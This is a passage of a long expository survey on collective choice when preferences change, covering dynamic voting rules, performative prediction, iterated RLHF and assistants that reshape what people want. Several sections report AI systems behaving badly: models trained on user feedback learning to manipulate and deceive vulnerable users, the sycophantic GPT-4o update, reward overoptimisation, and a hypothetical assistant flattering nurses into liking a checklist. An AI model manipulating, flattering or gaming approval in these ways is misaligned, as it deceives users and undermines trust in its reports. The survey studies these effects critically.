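Some familiar voting rules are the best policies for a group that is being led to agreement. *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability* (Boutilier and Procaccia, 2012) starts from the older idea that many voting rules select the option closest to being everyone's first choice, given some measure of how far each person's ranking would have to change. Plurality, which elects the option with the most first places, fits this description if every changed ranking counts as a distance of 1. An option that three of five people rank first is then at distance 2 from unanimity, and one that two of them rank first is at distance 3.

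Boutilier and Procaccia turn these distances into a process. In each period the reward is the number of people who currently rank the chosen option first. Anyone who doesn't rank it first either moves it to the top of their ranking, by the shortest route, or stays put. The probability of moving is set so that the expected reward lost while waiting for that person equals the person's distance *d*. If the probability is *p*, the expected loss *L* satisfies

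*L* = 1 + *γ*(1 − *p*)*L*,

because the person costs 1 now and, if still unconverted, costs *L* again from the next period. Setting *L* = *d* gives

*p* = (1/*d* − (1 − *γ*)) / *γ*.

The theorem holds for any whole-number distance between rankings that has a largest value *D*, and any discount factor *γ* above 1 − 1/*D*. Under the transition probabilities just described, the best policies are exactly the voting rules that minimise the total distance to unanimity. The value of always choosing the same option is *n*/(1 − *γ*) minus that option's total distance.

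Under plurality, *d* = 1, so the formula gives *p* = 1 and everyone who did not rank the chosen option first does so in the next period. With five people and *γ* = 0.9, an option with three supporters earns 3 now and 5 in every later period, for a discounted total of 3 + 45 = 48. An option with two supporters totals 2 + 45 = 47. The plurality winner is the better choice because it earns more in the first period.

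For the Borda count with three options, the distance is 2 for someone who ranks the chosen option second and 4 for someone who ranks it last. Suppose three of the five people rank the options ABC and the other two rank them BCA.

| | Process that fits plurality | Process that fits Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of conversion if the chosen option was second | 100% | 44% |
| Chance of conversion if the chosen option was last | 100% | 17% |
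| Value of always choosing A | 48 | 42 |
| Value of always choosing B | 47 | 44 |

The people, their rankings and the reward are the same in both columns. B does better in the second column because the three people who rank it second come to accept it fairly quickly, whereas the two who rank A last keep resisting A. On this reading, choosing between plurality and Borda partly involves predicting how readily people will change their minds.

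If the prediction is wrong, the rule steers the group badly. Both processes assume that every option gains supporters once the group adopts it, but in the hospital only A does. Counting each group as one person, C is worth 29 and A is worth 28 under plurality's process. With the hospital's real responses, C is worth 20 and A is still worth 28.

Boutilier and Procaccia acknowledge that their result depends on one reward function and on specially constructed transition probabilities, and they present it as a proof of concept. They also regard the reward as a reasonable measure of benefit to society, which is harder to accept when the choices themselves produce the agreement.

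### Long-run utilitarian policies

Kulkarni and Neth apply axioms to the reward instead of the policy. They also replace rankings with utilities, so that the strength of a preference counts. The reward ranks the options within each profile, and Kulkarni and Neth place four conditions on that ranking.

1. If everyone gets more utility from *x* than from *y*, then *x* ranks higher.
2. The order of *x* and *y* depends only on people's utilities for *x* and *y*.
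3. Exchanging two people's utilities changes nothing.
4. Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number changes nothing, and neither does adding a constant to one person's utilities for all options.

Adapting a classic theorem on utilitarianism, they show that a reward meets all four exactly when it ranks the options in every profile by total utility. They call a reward *quasi-utilitarian* if it is a strictly increasing function of total utility. A policy is *long-run quasi-utilitarian* if it maximises the expected discounted sum of such rewards. They propose this as a reasonable standard for groups whose preferences change.

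The function *f* does not change how options rank within a period, but it can reverse a decision over time. The hospital's raw ratings add up to 14 for A in the first period and 26 afterwards, while B always gets 16. If the reward is the total and *γ* = 0.9, always using A is worth 248 and always using B is worth 160. If *f* instead turns totals of 14, 16 and 26 into rewards of 0, 10 and 11, the ranking within each profile stays the same, but always using A is worth 99 and always using B is worth 100. The four conditions give no reason to prefer one function to the other.

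More seriously, the four conditions compare options only within a single profile, so they still hold if the reward includes a bonus that depends only on the profile, such as 100 points whenever the nurses rank A first. The bonus never affects which option earns most in a given period, but it can make converting the nurses to A the main aim of the policy. Kulkarni and Neth treat the four conditions as equivalent to quasi-utilitarianism, but a reward with this bonus meets all four and is not a function of total utility. Excluding it requires a fifth condition, that equal total utilities earn equal rewards across all profiles. An operator who accepts this condition has decided that a point of satisfaction counts the same whether the system served the person's earlier preference or replaced it. Whether it should count the same depends on whether the earlier or the later self has the better claim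 to judge.

### Choosing what everyone now disprefers

Parkes and Procaccia consider it self-evident that a policy should satisfy Pareto optimality in every period. They write that MoveOn's members would be outraged if they all preferred one cause to another and the organisation backed the second. Kulkarni and Neth instead require the reward to respect unanimous preferences, but let the policy choose an option that everyone likes less if it leads to enough satisfaction later. They concede that the stricter requirement may suit some settings, such as a series of votes.

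Suppose three nurses each rate their present notes 6 and a proposed checklist 4. After one period with the checklist, each would rate it 9 from then on and still rate the notes 6. With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.9, keeping the notes is worth 18/(1 − 0.9) = 180, and adopting the checklist is worth 12 + 0.9 × 270 = 255. Kulkarni and Neth's standard requires the checklist, although Parkes and Procaccia's constraint rules it out.

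Kulkarni and Neth's verdict looks right if this is a case of education. Suppose the checklist makes the nurses notice drug interactions they missed with the old notes, and they come to value it for that. Much training is unpopular at first, and a hospital that never introduced anything its staff disliked would give up improvements they would later defend.

Now suppose the assistant instead praises every entry the nurses make in the checklist and stops showing them what the old notes contained. The ratings again move from 4 to 9. In this case the constraint looks like a sensible protection, and under the long-run standard, the assistant should manipulate the nurses.

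Neither position can distinguish the two cases, because their profiles, probabilities and rewards are the same, and a profile doesn't record how a preference came about. An operator who wants to permit the first change and forbid the second needs information from outside the model.

One source of such information is what the nurses would say about the whole plan. Their ratings of 6 and 4 concern only what they would like to use this period. If the hospital explained that the checklist is tedious at first but catches dangerous drug combinations, they might well prefer the plan that starts with it, and choosing that plan would then override nobody. They would probably reject a plan to flatter them until they liked the checklist if the hospital explained that plan too. This test is limited because some kinds of learning are hard to appreciate in advance, and it fails if the explanation is biased.

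The reasons behind a unanimous preference matter too. One nurse may reject the checklist because she thinks it takes longer, and another because she thinks it omits allergies. If both are mistaken, their agreement is weak evidence against the checklist. But the hospital can correct those mistakes before it decides and check whether both nurses still reject the checklist, which is better than ignoring their agreement.

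The constraint also protects less against manipulation than the example suggests. It blocks the checklist only while all three nurses prefer the notes. An operator who wants the checklist could first use a permitted third style that changes one nurse's mind, and the constraint would then no longer apply. Changing what voters report may be enough. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) studies a planner who controls the order in which voters see the options, and identifies cases in which this lets her influence the result, depending on the voting rule and what she knows about the voters' preferences.

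Undoing a change that manipulation produced can even violate Pareto optimality. If a period of A has made A everyone's favourite, a hospital could not return to C without breaking the axiom, even if it discovered that the assistant had manipulated its nurses.

Economists have looked for conditions on preference change that make such sequences easier to judge. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) argues that a reasonable concept of progress is compatible with endogenous preferences if they change adaptively, which roughly means that people come to favour what they already have. A series of steps, each an improvement by the preferences people hold at the time, then cannot lead back to where it started. This supports gradual changes that people accept as they go. However, it doesn't separate the nurses' two cases, because people who grow used to flattery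 are also coming to favour what they already have.

The strongest argument for the constraint is that, under the long-run standard, an operator can override everyone on very little evidence. Suppose the hospital is unsure whether the checklist will win the nurses over. With probability *q* all three come to rate it 9, and otherwise nothing changes and the hospital goes back to the notes. Trying it loses 6 points now and gains 9 points per period later if it works, for an expected gain of 81*q* after discounting. By the long-run standard, the trial is worthwhile whenever *q* exceeds 6/81, or about 7 per cent. Kulkarni and Neth are right that a unanimous present preference should not settle every case, but few operators can estimate a 7 per cent chance of winning people over well enough to act on it. A reasonable default is to keep the constraint and make exceptions only when the people affected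 have approved the plan knowing its expected effects.

### When people revise their positions in response to one another

In Parkes and Procaccia's model, people respond to the group's choice but not to each other. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* studies which aggregation rule emerges when agents do respond to each other and no one deliberately combines their preferences. The agents could be, for example, AI models that different institutions train separately.

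Each agent holds a policy, a set of probabilities over possible responses. In each round it raises the probability of responses that do well by its own preferences and pays a penalty for moving away from an anchor:

new probability of *y* ∝ anchor probability of *y* × exp(win rate of *y* / *c*).

The win rate is the probability that the agent's own annotators prefer *y* to a response drawn from a comparison policy. The number *c* is the agent's caution, and a higher *c* keeps the agent closer to the anchor. The anchor and the comparison policy can either stay fixed or follow an average of the policies the agent currently observes.

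In the paper's example, a central agent prefers response X to response Y by 6 points of reward, and two others prefer Y to X by 1 point. All three are equally cautious. The outcome depends on what the agents adopt from each other.

| | Fixed comparison policy | Comparison with the others' current policies |
|---|---|---|
| Own fixed anchor | Each agent keeps its own answer | The agents influence each other but still differ |
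| Anchor follows the others | All settle on X | All settle on Y |

When the anchors follow the others, the whole network ends up with a single rule, in which each agent's weight is its influence divided by its caution. An agent's influence is the share of time a random walk spends at that agent if each step goes from the current agent to one it observes. The central agent has an influence of 1/4, and the other two have 3/8 each.

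With a fixed comparison policy, the network adds up weighted rewards. X wins because the central agent contributes 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 in its favour, while the others contribute only 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 in favour of Y. When the agents compare responses with each other's current policies, only the probability of winning each comparison counts. The central agent's near-certain preference for X is at most 0.5 above an even chance, which contributes about 0.125. The others choose Y 73 per cent of the time, which is 0.23 above an even chance and contributes about 0.17, so Y wins. The second result also extends to less simple cases, where the group's combined policy, averaged over many rounds, comes close to a maximal lottery, a randomised choice that no alternative beats on average.

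These weights can be very unequal. If many agents observe one central agent, and each gives it twice as much attention as it gives all of them combined, the central agent has two thirds of the influence, however many followers it has. When the network adds up rewards, an agent can also gain influence by training its reward model to give rewards on a larger numerical scale. If the central agent in the example never updates while the other two keep learning from it, they end up giving X a probability of 0.71 and Y only 0.26, even though both prefer Y.

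The theory assumes that every agent optimises perfectly in each round. The paper tested the result without that assumption by training three copies of a small language model for 25 rounds, each towards a different quality that people had rated. In one run a central model had the largest weight because it was less cautious, and in the other because it received more attention. On prompts where the weighted and unweighted sums favoured different responses, the group's combined policy matched the theory's prediction 94 per cent of the time in the first run and 93 per cent in the second. The test covered only a choice between two existing responses, so it does not show what the models would write themselves.

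Throughout, each agent's underlying preferences stay the same and only its policy changes. In *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026), the preferences themselves change. Each agent holds a ranking, computes a Borda-type summary of the rankings around it, and moves at most one step towards that summary in each round. If a step swaps two neighbouring options, an agent that holds ABC needs at least three rounds to reach CBA.

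Both models raise the same difficulty for an operator who collects ratings. The raters may already have combined their views before the survey, with weights that depend on who listens to whom. In the example where all three agents settle on X, a survey of their positions would show unanimous support for X, although two of the three prefer Y. Giving each agent one vote in the survey would not restore equal weight.

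### Learning how people will respond

The operator must know the transition probabilities to use any policy discussed here, except those that emerge by themselves. Parkes and Procaccia take the probabilities as given. They suggest that machine learning, marketing research or psychology might supply them, and argue that even roughly dividing people into a few types would improve on current practice. But Boutilier and Procaccia say the probabilities may be difficult or even impossible to obtain.

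The number of unknowns alone is a problem. For each type, current ranking and choice, the operator needs a probability for every ranking that could follow. Three options require 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 separate numbers per type, and five options require 71,400. Experience supplies only some of these numbers. A hospital that has always used style A has no data on the 60 numbers per type that describe responses to B and C, and it needs those to judge whether A is the better choice.

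Noise in survey answers can look like conversion. If nurses were as inconsistent as the participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, 6 to 20 per cent of those who usually prefer the notes would pick the checklist in the next survey without having changed their minds. An operator who mistook those answers for lasting conversions could easily conclude that the chance of success was above the 7 per cent that makes the checklist worth imposing. Optimisation makes such errors worse, because choosing the option with the highest estimated conversion rate tends to mean choosing one whose rate the operator has overestimated.

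The model assumes that the next ranking depends only on the present one, but in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people's attachment to a warm AI built up with repeated use. Parkes and Procaccia note that the state can include past profiles. For the hospital, including just one raises the number of states from 216 to 46,656, and a policy that uses the past profile is no longer an ordinary voting rule. The model also assumes that people's preferences change independently, which fails if nurses on the same ward talk to each other.

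Operators also never see preferences directly. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* points out that each evaluator in RLHF sees only a small subset of the prompts and responses, so the operator does not have even one complete profile, let alone a sequence of them. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) develops a theory for an analyst who observes choices when past choices both reveal preferences and alter them. It proves that such preferences can produce patterns of choice that are impossible when preferences change only for external reasons. Some data could therefore rule out purely external change, but data that fit external change cannot rule out the broader theory, because it allows all the same patterns.

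Trying out an option is the most direct way to learn its effects, but the trial also changes what the participants want. The hospital can use style A for a month to learn how it affects the nurses, but it may then be unable to restore their earlier preferences. An operator with no transition model can still retrain on whatever ratings come in, but the system will then keep changing what people want in a direction nobody planned.

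## Retraining on ratings the system has influenced

An operator may retrain the system on each new round of ratings instead of trying to predict how people will respond. Each version then changes the ratings used to train the next, and the process may settle on one system or keep switching between several. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of loop for predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

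### Stable and optimal systems

Write θ for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data people generate after an operator deploys it. In the hospital, *D*(θ) would be the ratings that patients, nurses and administrators give after a period with the assistant. A loss function measures how badly a model fits the data. Retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest expected loss on *D*(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data it has produced, so that retraining returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that model would produce. The operator can check stability by comparing models on the same data, but to check optimality they have to know how the data would change with each model.

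If the hospital picks the style with the highest sum of raw ratings, it has two stable choices. After a period of using B, the ratings are unchanged and B still leads with 16 points, so the hospital keeps B. A period of using A raises A's total to 26, so the hospital keeps A. The hospital therefore stays with whichever style it starts with. Only A is optimal, because it earns 26 points after a period of use and B earns 16.

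Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. In one version, a forecast of 50 per cent gives a true chance of 70 per cent, and each 5-point increase in the forecast raises the true chance by 1 point. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75 per cent, which matches the true chance at that forecast. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83 per cent, even though the true chance is then only 77 per cent. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. Retraining never reaches this forecast because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the new forecast will change the true chance.

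### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Their condition combines three quantities:

ρ = (shift in the data per unit of change in the model) × (change in the loss's slope per unit of shift in the data) / (curvature of the loss).

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ, so if ρ is 0.5, the distance at least halves every time. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Under similar assumptions, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most proportional to how strongly the data respond to the model.

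Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where the loss is a straight line and retraining jumps forever between the two most extreme models, however weak the influence. Retraining can also fail when a small change in the system causes a large change in people's responses. Suppose the detail in notes is measured from 0 to 1, and readers all ask for 1 when they get 0.5 or less and for 0 when they get more than 0.5. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, and no level of detail is stable.

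### A two-group illustration

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Two groups of equal size say how much detail they want in a discharge note, on a scale from 0 to 10. Group *i* originally wants *m*ᵢ. Once the system serves *x*, the group wants

(1 − *e*ᵢ) × *m*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ × *x*.

Here *e*ᵢ is the group's *susceptibility*, which measures how far its wants move towards what the system serves, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The formula resembles a 1990 model by Friedkin and Johnsen, described in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, in which people stay partly attached to their first opinion while their neighbours influence them.

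In every round the operator asks both groups what they want now and serves the average. The gap between what a group wants and what it gets is (1 − *e*ᵢ)(*m*ᵢ − *x*). The system is stable when these gaps, counted as positive or negative, add up to zero, which gives

*x* = Σ(1 − *e*ᵢ)*m*ᵢ / Σ(1 − *e*ᵢ).

The operator weights the groups equally in every round, yet the result is an average of their original wants weighted by resistance to influence.

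Suppose the two groups originally want 2 and 6, with susceptibilities of 0.8 and 0. The operator starts at the average, 4. The first group then comes to want 3.6, so the operator moves to the new average, 4.8. Further rounds give 5.12, then 5.25, and eventually 5.33. Each round shrinks the distance to the stable point to 0.4 of what it was, because the average susceptibility is 0.4.

An operator who foresees the influence can do better by the same measure. Minimising the sum of the squared gaps gives weights of (1 − *e*ᵢ)², here 0.04 and 1, and an *x* of 5.85. The second group then counts 25 times as much as the first, compared with 5 times at the stable point.

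| | At the first survey | Stable point | Optimal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system serves | 4.00 | 5.33 | 5.85 |
| First group's measured gap | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Second group's measured gap | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| First group's distance from its original want | 2.00 | 3.33 | 3.85 |
| Second group's distance from its original want | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

In the latest survey, retraining has cut both gaps by two thirds and treats the groups equally, so a fairness audit of that survey would find nothing wrong. Compared with what the groups originally wanted, though, the second group has gained and the first has lost. If the operator accounts for the system's influence on what people want but still minimises the measured gaps, the first group loses even more.

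A susceptible group can be outweighed even when it is the majority. If the first group makes up 80 of every 100 people, its weight at the stable point is 80 × 0.2 = 16, compared with 20 × 1 = 20 for the other 20 people. The system settles at 4.22, although people originally wanted 2.8 on average.

People's original wants keep some influence in this model. If people instead moved from whatever they wanted last, the first group would follow the second until both wanted 6, and the first group's original want would have no influence.

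### Randomising between models

Farina and Perdomo report that Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when ρ is clearly above 1. This puts it in the same class of difficulty as computing Nash equilibria in games, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. A stable model may not exist if responses jump, which is common when decisions depend on cut-offs. For example, schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and actual graduation rates jump at that threshold.

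*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both problems by letting the operator choose at random from several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. In the example where readers always ask for the opposite extreme, the operator could use a detail level of 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. Half the readers then ask for 1 and half for 0. The mixture's average squared error is 0.2601. The best single level on the same data is 0.5, with an error of 0.25, so the mixture is within about 0.01 of being stable.

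Many standard training methods produce such mixtures without being designed to. An algorithm's *regret* is the loss it has accumulated minus the loss the best single model would have had on the same data. Farina and Perdomo prove that if average regret shrinks to zero, an equal mixture of all the models deployed so far becomes stable, however people respond. The proof works because regret and stability are defined by nearly the same comparison, between the models used and one alternative on data already produced.

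One method that qualifies in this example is to retrain on all the data collected so far. An operator that starts at 0 then serves 1, 0.50, 0.67, 0.50, 0.60, 0.50, 0.57 and so on, approaching the midpoint. Retraining on only the latest batch would make the served values swing endlessly.

The method can require many deployments, which are often scarcer than data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The paper's faster procedure needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of adjustable parameters, and the paper proves that no procedure can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. When ρ is 1 or less, the operator can also replace the mixture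 this procedure finds with its average, which is a single stable model.

A hospital that tunes five or ten settings could use this procedure, but a language model has billions of parameters and does not meet the procedure's requirement that the loss be convex in them. Stability also does not show whose wants the system serves. The two-group system is already stable at 5.33, and if everyone had a susceptibility of 1, every possible system would be stable.

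### Reinforcement learning

A system that acts over many steps can change both what people reward and the situations it faces. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to this case by letting both the rewards and the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process depend on the policy in use. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it produces, while an optimal policy gets the most reward after the environment has responded to it.

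Their example has two actions. If a policy takes the first action with probability *q*, that action earns 0.5 − *kq* and the second earns 0.5 + *kq*, where *k* is a small positive number. Always taking the second action is stable and earns 0.5. Taking the first a quarter of the time earns more, averaging 0.5 + *k*/8. Similarly, the hospital's assistant would occasionally write notes in a style people like less because this makes them appreciate the other style more. Retraining would remove the disliked style because that style scores lower on any given batch of ratings.

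Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to an approximately stable policy if the operator adds a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, the required penalty weight is about 2 million. If no single reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a policy trained with this penalty would hardly respond to ratings. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller penalties may work in practice, but the guarantee does not cover them.

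People also respond gradually. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) model each new environment as depending on both the previous one and the current policy, and give chatbot users as an example. One remedy is to keep a policy in place for several rounds before retraining, so that the operator learns from people who have had time to adjust. Their own algorithm also combines the data from those rounds.

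They assume that if a policy stays in place long enough, the environment approaches a limit that does not depend on where it started. This rules out lasting effects from earlier policies. Under this assumption, a nurse whom an earlier assistant flattered for a year and a colleague who never used it would eventually respond to the new assistant as if they had the same history.

Most of this work aims for stable policies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, consider such policies second best and present what they describe as the first method that reaches an optimal policy in a practical amount of computation, again if the penalty outweighs the environment's response. The method tries pairs of slightly different policies, compares the reward each earns after the environment has reacted, and moves in the better direction.

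This is an improvement for a recommender system with a sound measure of success. But if the reward is people's current approval, the operator would be experimenting to find which changes in people produce the highest reward. In the two-group illustration, the optimal point was further than the stable point from what the susceptible group first wanted. "Optimal" in this literature means optimal by the stated objective, which has no term for what people wanted before.

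### Iterated RLHF

In iterated RLHF, developers repeat the whole procedure several times, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. They do this to correct *overoptimisation*, in which a policy learns to get high scores for responses people do not prefer by exploiting errors in the reward model. The new comparisons can expose those errors because they cover the kinds of response the latest policy writes.

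Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the procedure over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimisation tended to fall from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Fitting each reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only those from the latest round. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most robust choice, while policies that started from the previous round's version often failed to recover from early mistakes.

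A larger, fixed reward model supplied all the labels in place of human raters. This gave Wolf and colleagues a known standard for measuring overoptimisation, but it also meant that the raters' preferences could not change. The experiment therefore supports retraining as a way to approach a fixed target, but does not test what happens when the target moves towards the system.

Their two best choices might slow this movement. In the two-group illustration, an operator who averages all the surveys so far reaches 4.77 after four retrainings, while one who uses only the latest survey reaches 5.30. Both eventually reach 5.33, because the early answers become a smaller and smaller share of the data.

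The starting model matters because retraining penalizes moving away from it. Suppose the operator gives the starting point as much weight as the groups' current average. If the starting point stays at 4, the system settles at 4.5. If each round starts from the previous system, the system still settles at 5.33, but takes longer to get there. A penalty that looks strict in each round can therefore allow any amount of drift over many rounds.

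The convergence theorems do not show whether iterated RLHF with real users would be stable, because their proofs require a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, and a neural network's loss is not. It is also unknown whether ρ is below 1, because nobody has measured how strongly users' preferences respond to a given change in a language model. In the near-tie that Kim and colleagues describe, RLHF without its penalty switches entirely from one response to another when a few people change their minds. If users grow fond of whatever they get, an early narrow winner would then become entrenched. If they tire of it, the system could alternate between the two responses.

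### Simulated users

A single served value *x* also understates what a language model can do, because the model can respond differently to different people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to get positive ratings through manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

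Average approval would barely reveal manipulation that targets only vulnerable users. If it raised approval among the vulnerable 2 per cent from 50 to 100 per cent, overall approval would rise by one percentage point. Training still rewards the manipulation, because the policy is rewarded for each conversation separately and loses no reward with the other 98 per cent.

The experiment shows that training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate users. The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many real users are vulnerable. Manipulating someone into giving a thumbs-up also doesn't necessarily change what they want in a lasting way.

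*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates populations, usually of 1,000 people, in which each person has a personal assistant. The simulation represents a person's values as a point in space. Experience pulls the point towards the values that suit current conditions, friends pull it towards the average of their values, and the assistant pulls it towards its record of what the person has valued. The assistant updates that record as the person changes, but with a delay.

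If conditions drift steadily, a person without friends in the model trails behind them by

drift per step × (α + λ) / (λ × *w*),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is the speed at which it updates its record, and *w* is the speed at which the person learns from experience. The default values are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05. The person is then 40 steps' worth of drift behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. At α = 0.5, the lag is 120 steps.

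In all these cases with an active pull, the distance between the person's values and the assistant's record of them stays at 10 steps' worth. A developer who checks only whether assistants match their users would therefore miss the growing lag. Users would miss it too, and in this model they rely on an assistant more the better it matches them. After a sudden large change in conditions, simulated people with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) kept their outdated values and kept using the assistant heavily, which the paper calls a trust trap.

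The lag can also slow change across society if institutions follow what people currently value. If institutions adjust as fast as people learn, and α equals λ, conditions change at a third of the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. They would change at half that speed if the assistants had no influence on people's values.

As a remedy, the paper proposes assistants that reduce their pull on a person whose values have fallen behind current conditions and update their record of those values faster. If an assistant only reduces its pull, the old record remains and later draws the person back. The assistant would also have to know which values suit current conditions. The simulation specifies these, but in real life people disagree about them.

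These results assume that an assistant pulls people towards their own past, which nobody has yet measured. The model defines well-being as closeness to values that keep changing, so it almost follows from the definition that a strong pull reduces well-being. The two-group illustration instead assumes that one shared system pulls everyone towards the same place, which would need separate evidence. Personal assistants may stop individuals from changing, while a shared system could make people who are more easily influenced resemble the rest.

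### Deployed systems

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks for such effects in real use, a mathematical model and simulations. It defines lock-in as the entrenchment of confident false beliefs across a population through feedback loops. In its mathematical model, lock-in comes from the feedback loop combined with too much trust in the AI.

Suppose people think a claim is twice as likely to be true as false, and a model trained on their writing gives the same odds of 2 to 1. If they treat its answer as independent evidence, they multiply the odds and arrive at 4 to 1. The next model, trained on what they now write, gives 4 to 1, and they move to 16 to 1. Another round takes them to 256 to 1, even though nobody has learned anything new about the claim.

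In the paper's simulations, diversity of views falls before lock-in is complete, so this fall could serve as an early sign. The researchers also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found drops in the diversity of concepts that coincided with the release of new model versions. They describe this as partial support for their hypothesis. The timing suggests that the models played a role, but a new version can also attract different users or prompt the same users to try different tasks. A narrower range of concepts in conversations also doesn't show that users have become confident in a false belief.

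The best-documented case of approval ratings making a widely used system worse is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

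The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' memory settings also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy at the time, and it launched the model because users had responded well. It later called the launch the wrong decision. The comparison test could not have caught the problem, because it measured the same approval that the training had raised.

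The episode occurred in a deployed system that had about 500 million weekly users at the time. It provides evidence for one link in the loop, that training on approval ratings makes a model more agreeable, but none for the other, that the model changes what users want. The update was in full use for only a few days, and OpenAI reported no measurements of users' preferences before and after. The explanation of the cause also comes from OpenAI, and outsiders could not test it by retraining the model without the new signal.

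OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users come to regret, since their later ratings would count against it, but not with flattery they come to like, since their later ratings would count in its favour. In the two-group illustration, the operator who looks furthest ahead serves 5.85, and the group that first asked for 2 reports a gap of only 0.77.

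## Which version of a stakeholder's preferences should count

In the two-group illustration, the optimal system ends up close to what the susceptible group wants by the end, but far from what it wanted at first. Whether the operator has served this group well depends on which of these preferences counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide this for a single person and find that each either permits influence that people may object to or forbids almost everything. An operator with several groups has the same problem and must also weigh one group's earlier and later preferences against another's.

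### Selves that judge each other

Carroll and colleagues' model, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, plus a set of *cognitive states*, each with its own reward function. A cognitive state covers whatever affects how a person judges an outcome. It includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences because current methods of learning rewards from human feedback cannot cleanly separate them. The AI system's actions can change both the world and the person's cognitive state. Below, a *self* means a person in one cognitive state.

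Parkes and Procaccia's model has a single reward for each combination of profile and choice, whereas the model here lets every self judge every step, including steps at which a different self is present. This allows the model here to represent someone who objects now to a system manipulating them in the future, even if they would be happy about it then.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. One step of exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and one step without it turns him back. The two Bobs assign these rewards to each step:

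| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The first Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to start believing them, while the second always wants to see them, even if he were to stop. No policy is best for both, which Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*.

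They define a policy as influencing a person if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than it would be under an inaction policy, where the system never does anything. Estimating what people would have wanted under inaction is a separate problem. Because the definition compares whole distributions, it includes changes that don't affect the average. For example, if style A were equally likely to raise or lower a nurse's rating by 3 points, it would influence her even though her expected rating would stay the same.

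An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal under that objective influences the person. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, if random actions changed people, an objective that rewarded a system only for acting at random would create an influence incentive.

### Eight objectives

To pick a best policy, an operator must decide whose judgment counts at each step. The table shows what eight options imply for Bob, over three or more steps, and for Derek. Carroll and colleagues adapt Derek's character from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he dislikes it once he does.

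| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self present at each step | Becomes a believer | Left alone |
| Final | The self at the end | Becomes a believer | A poet until the last step |
| Initial | The self at the start | Left alone | Becomes a poet |
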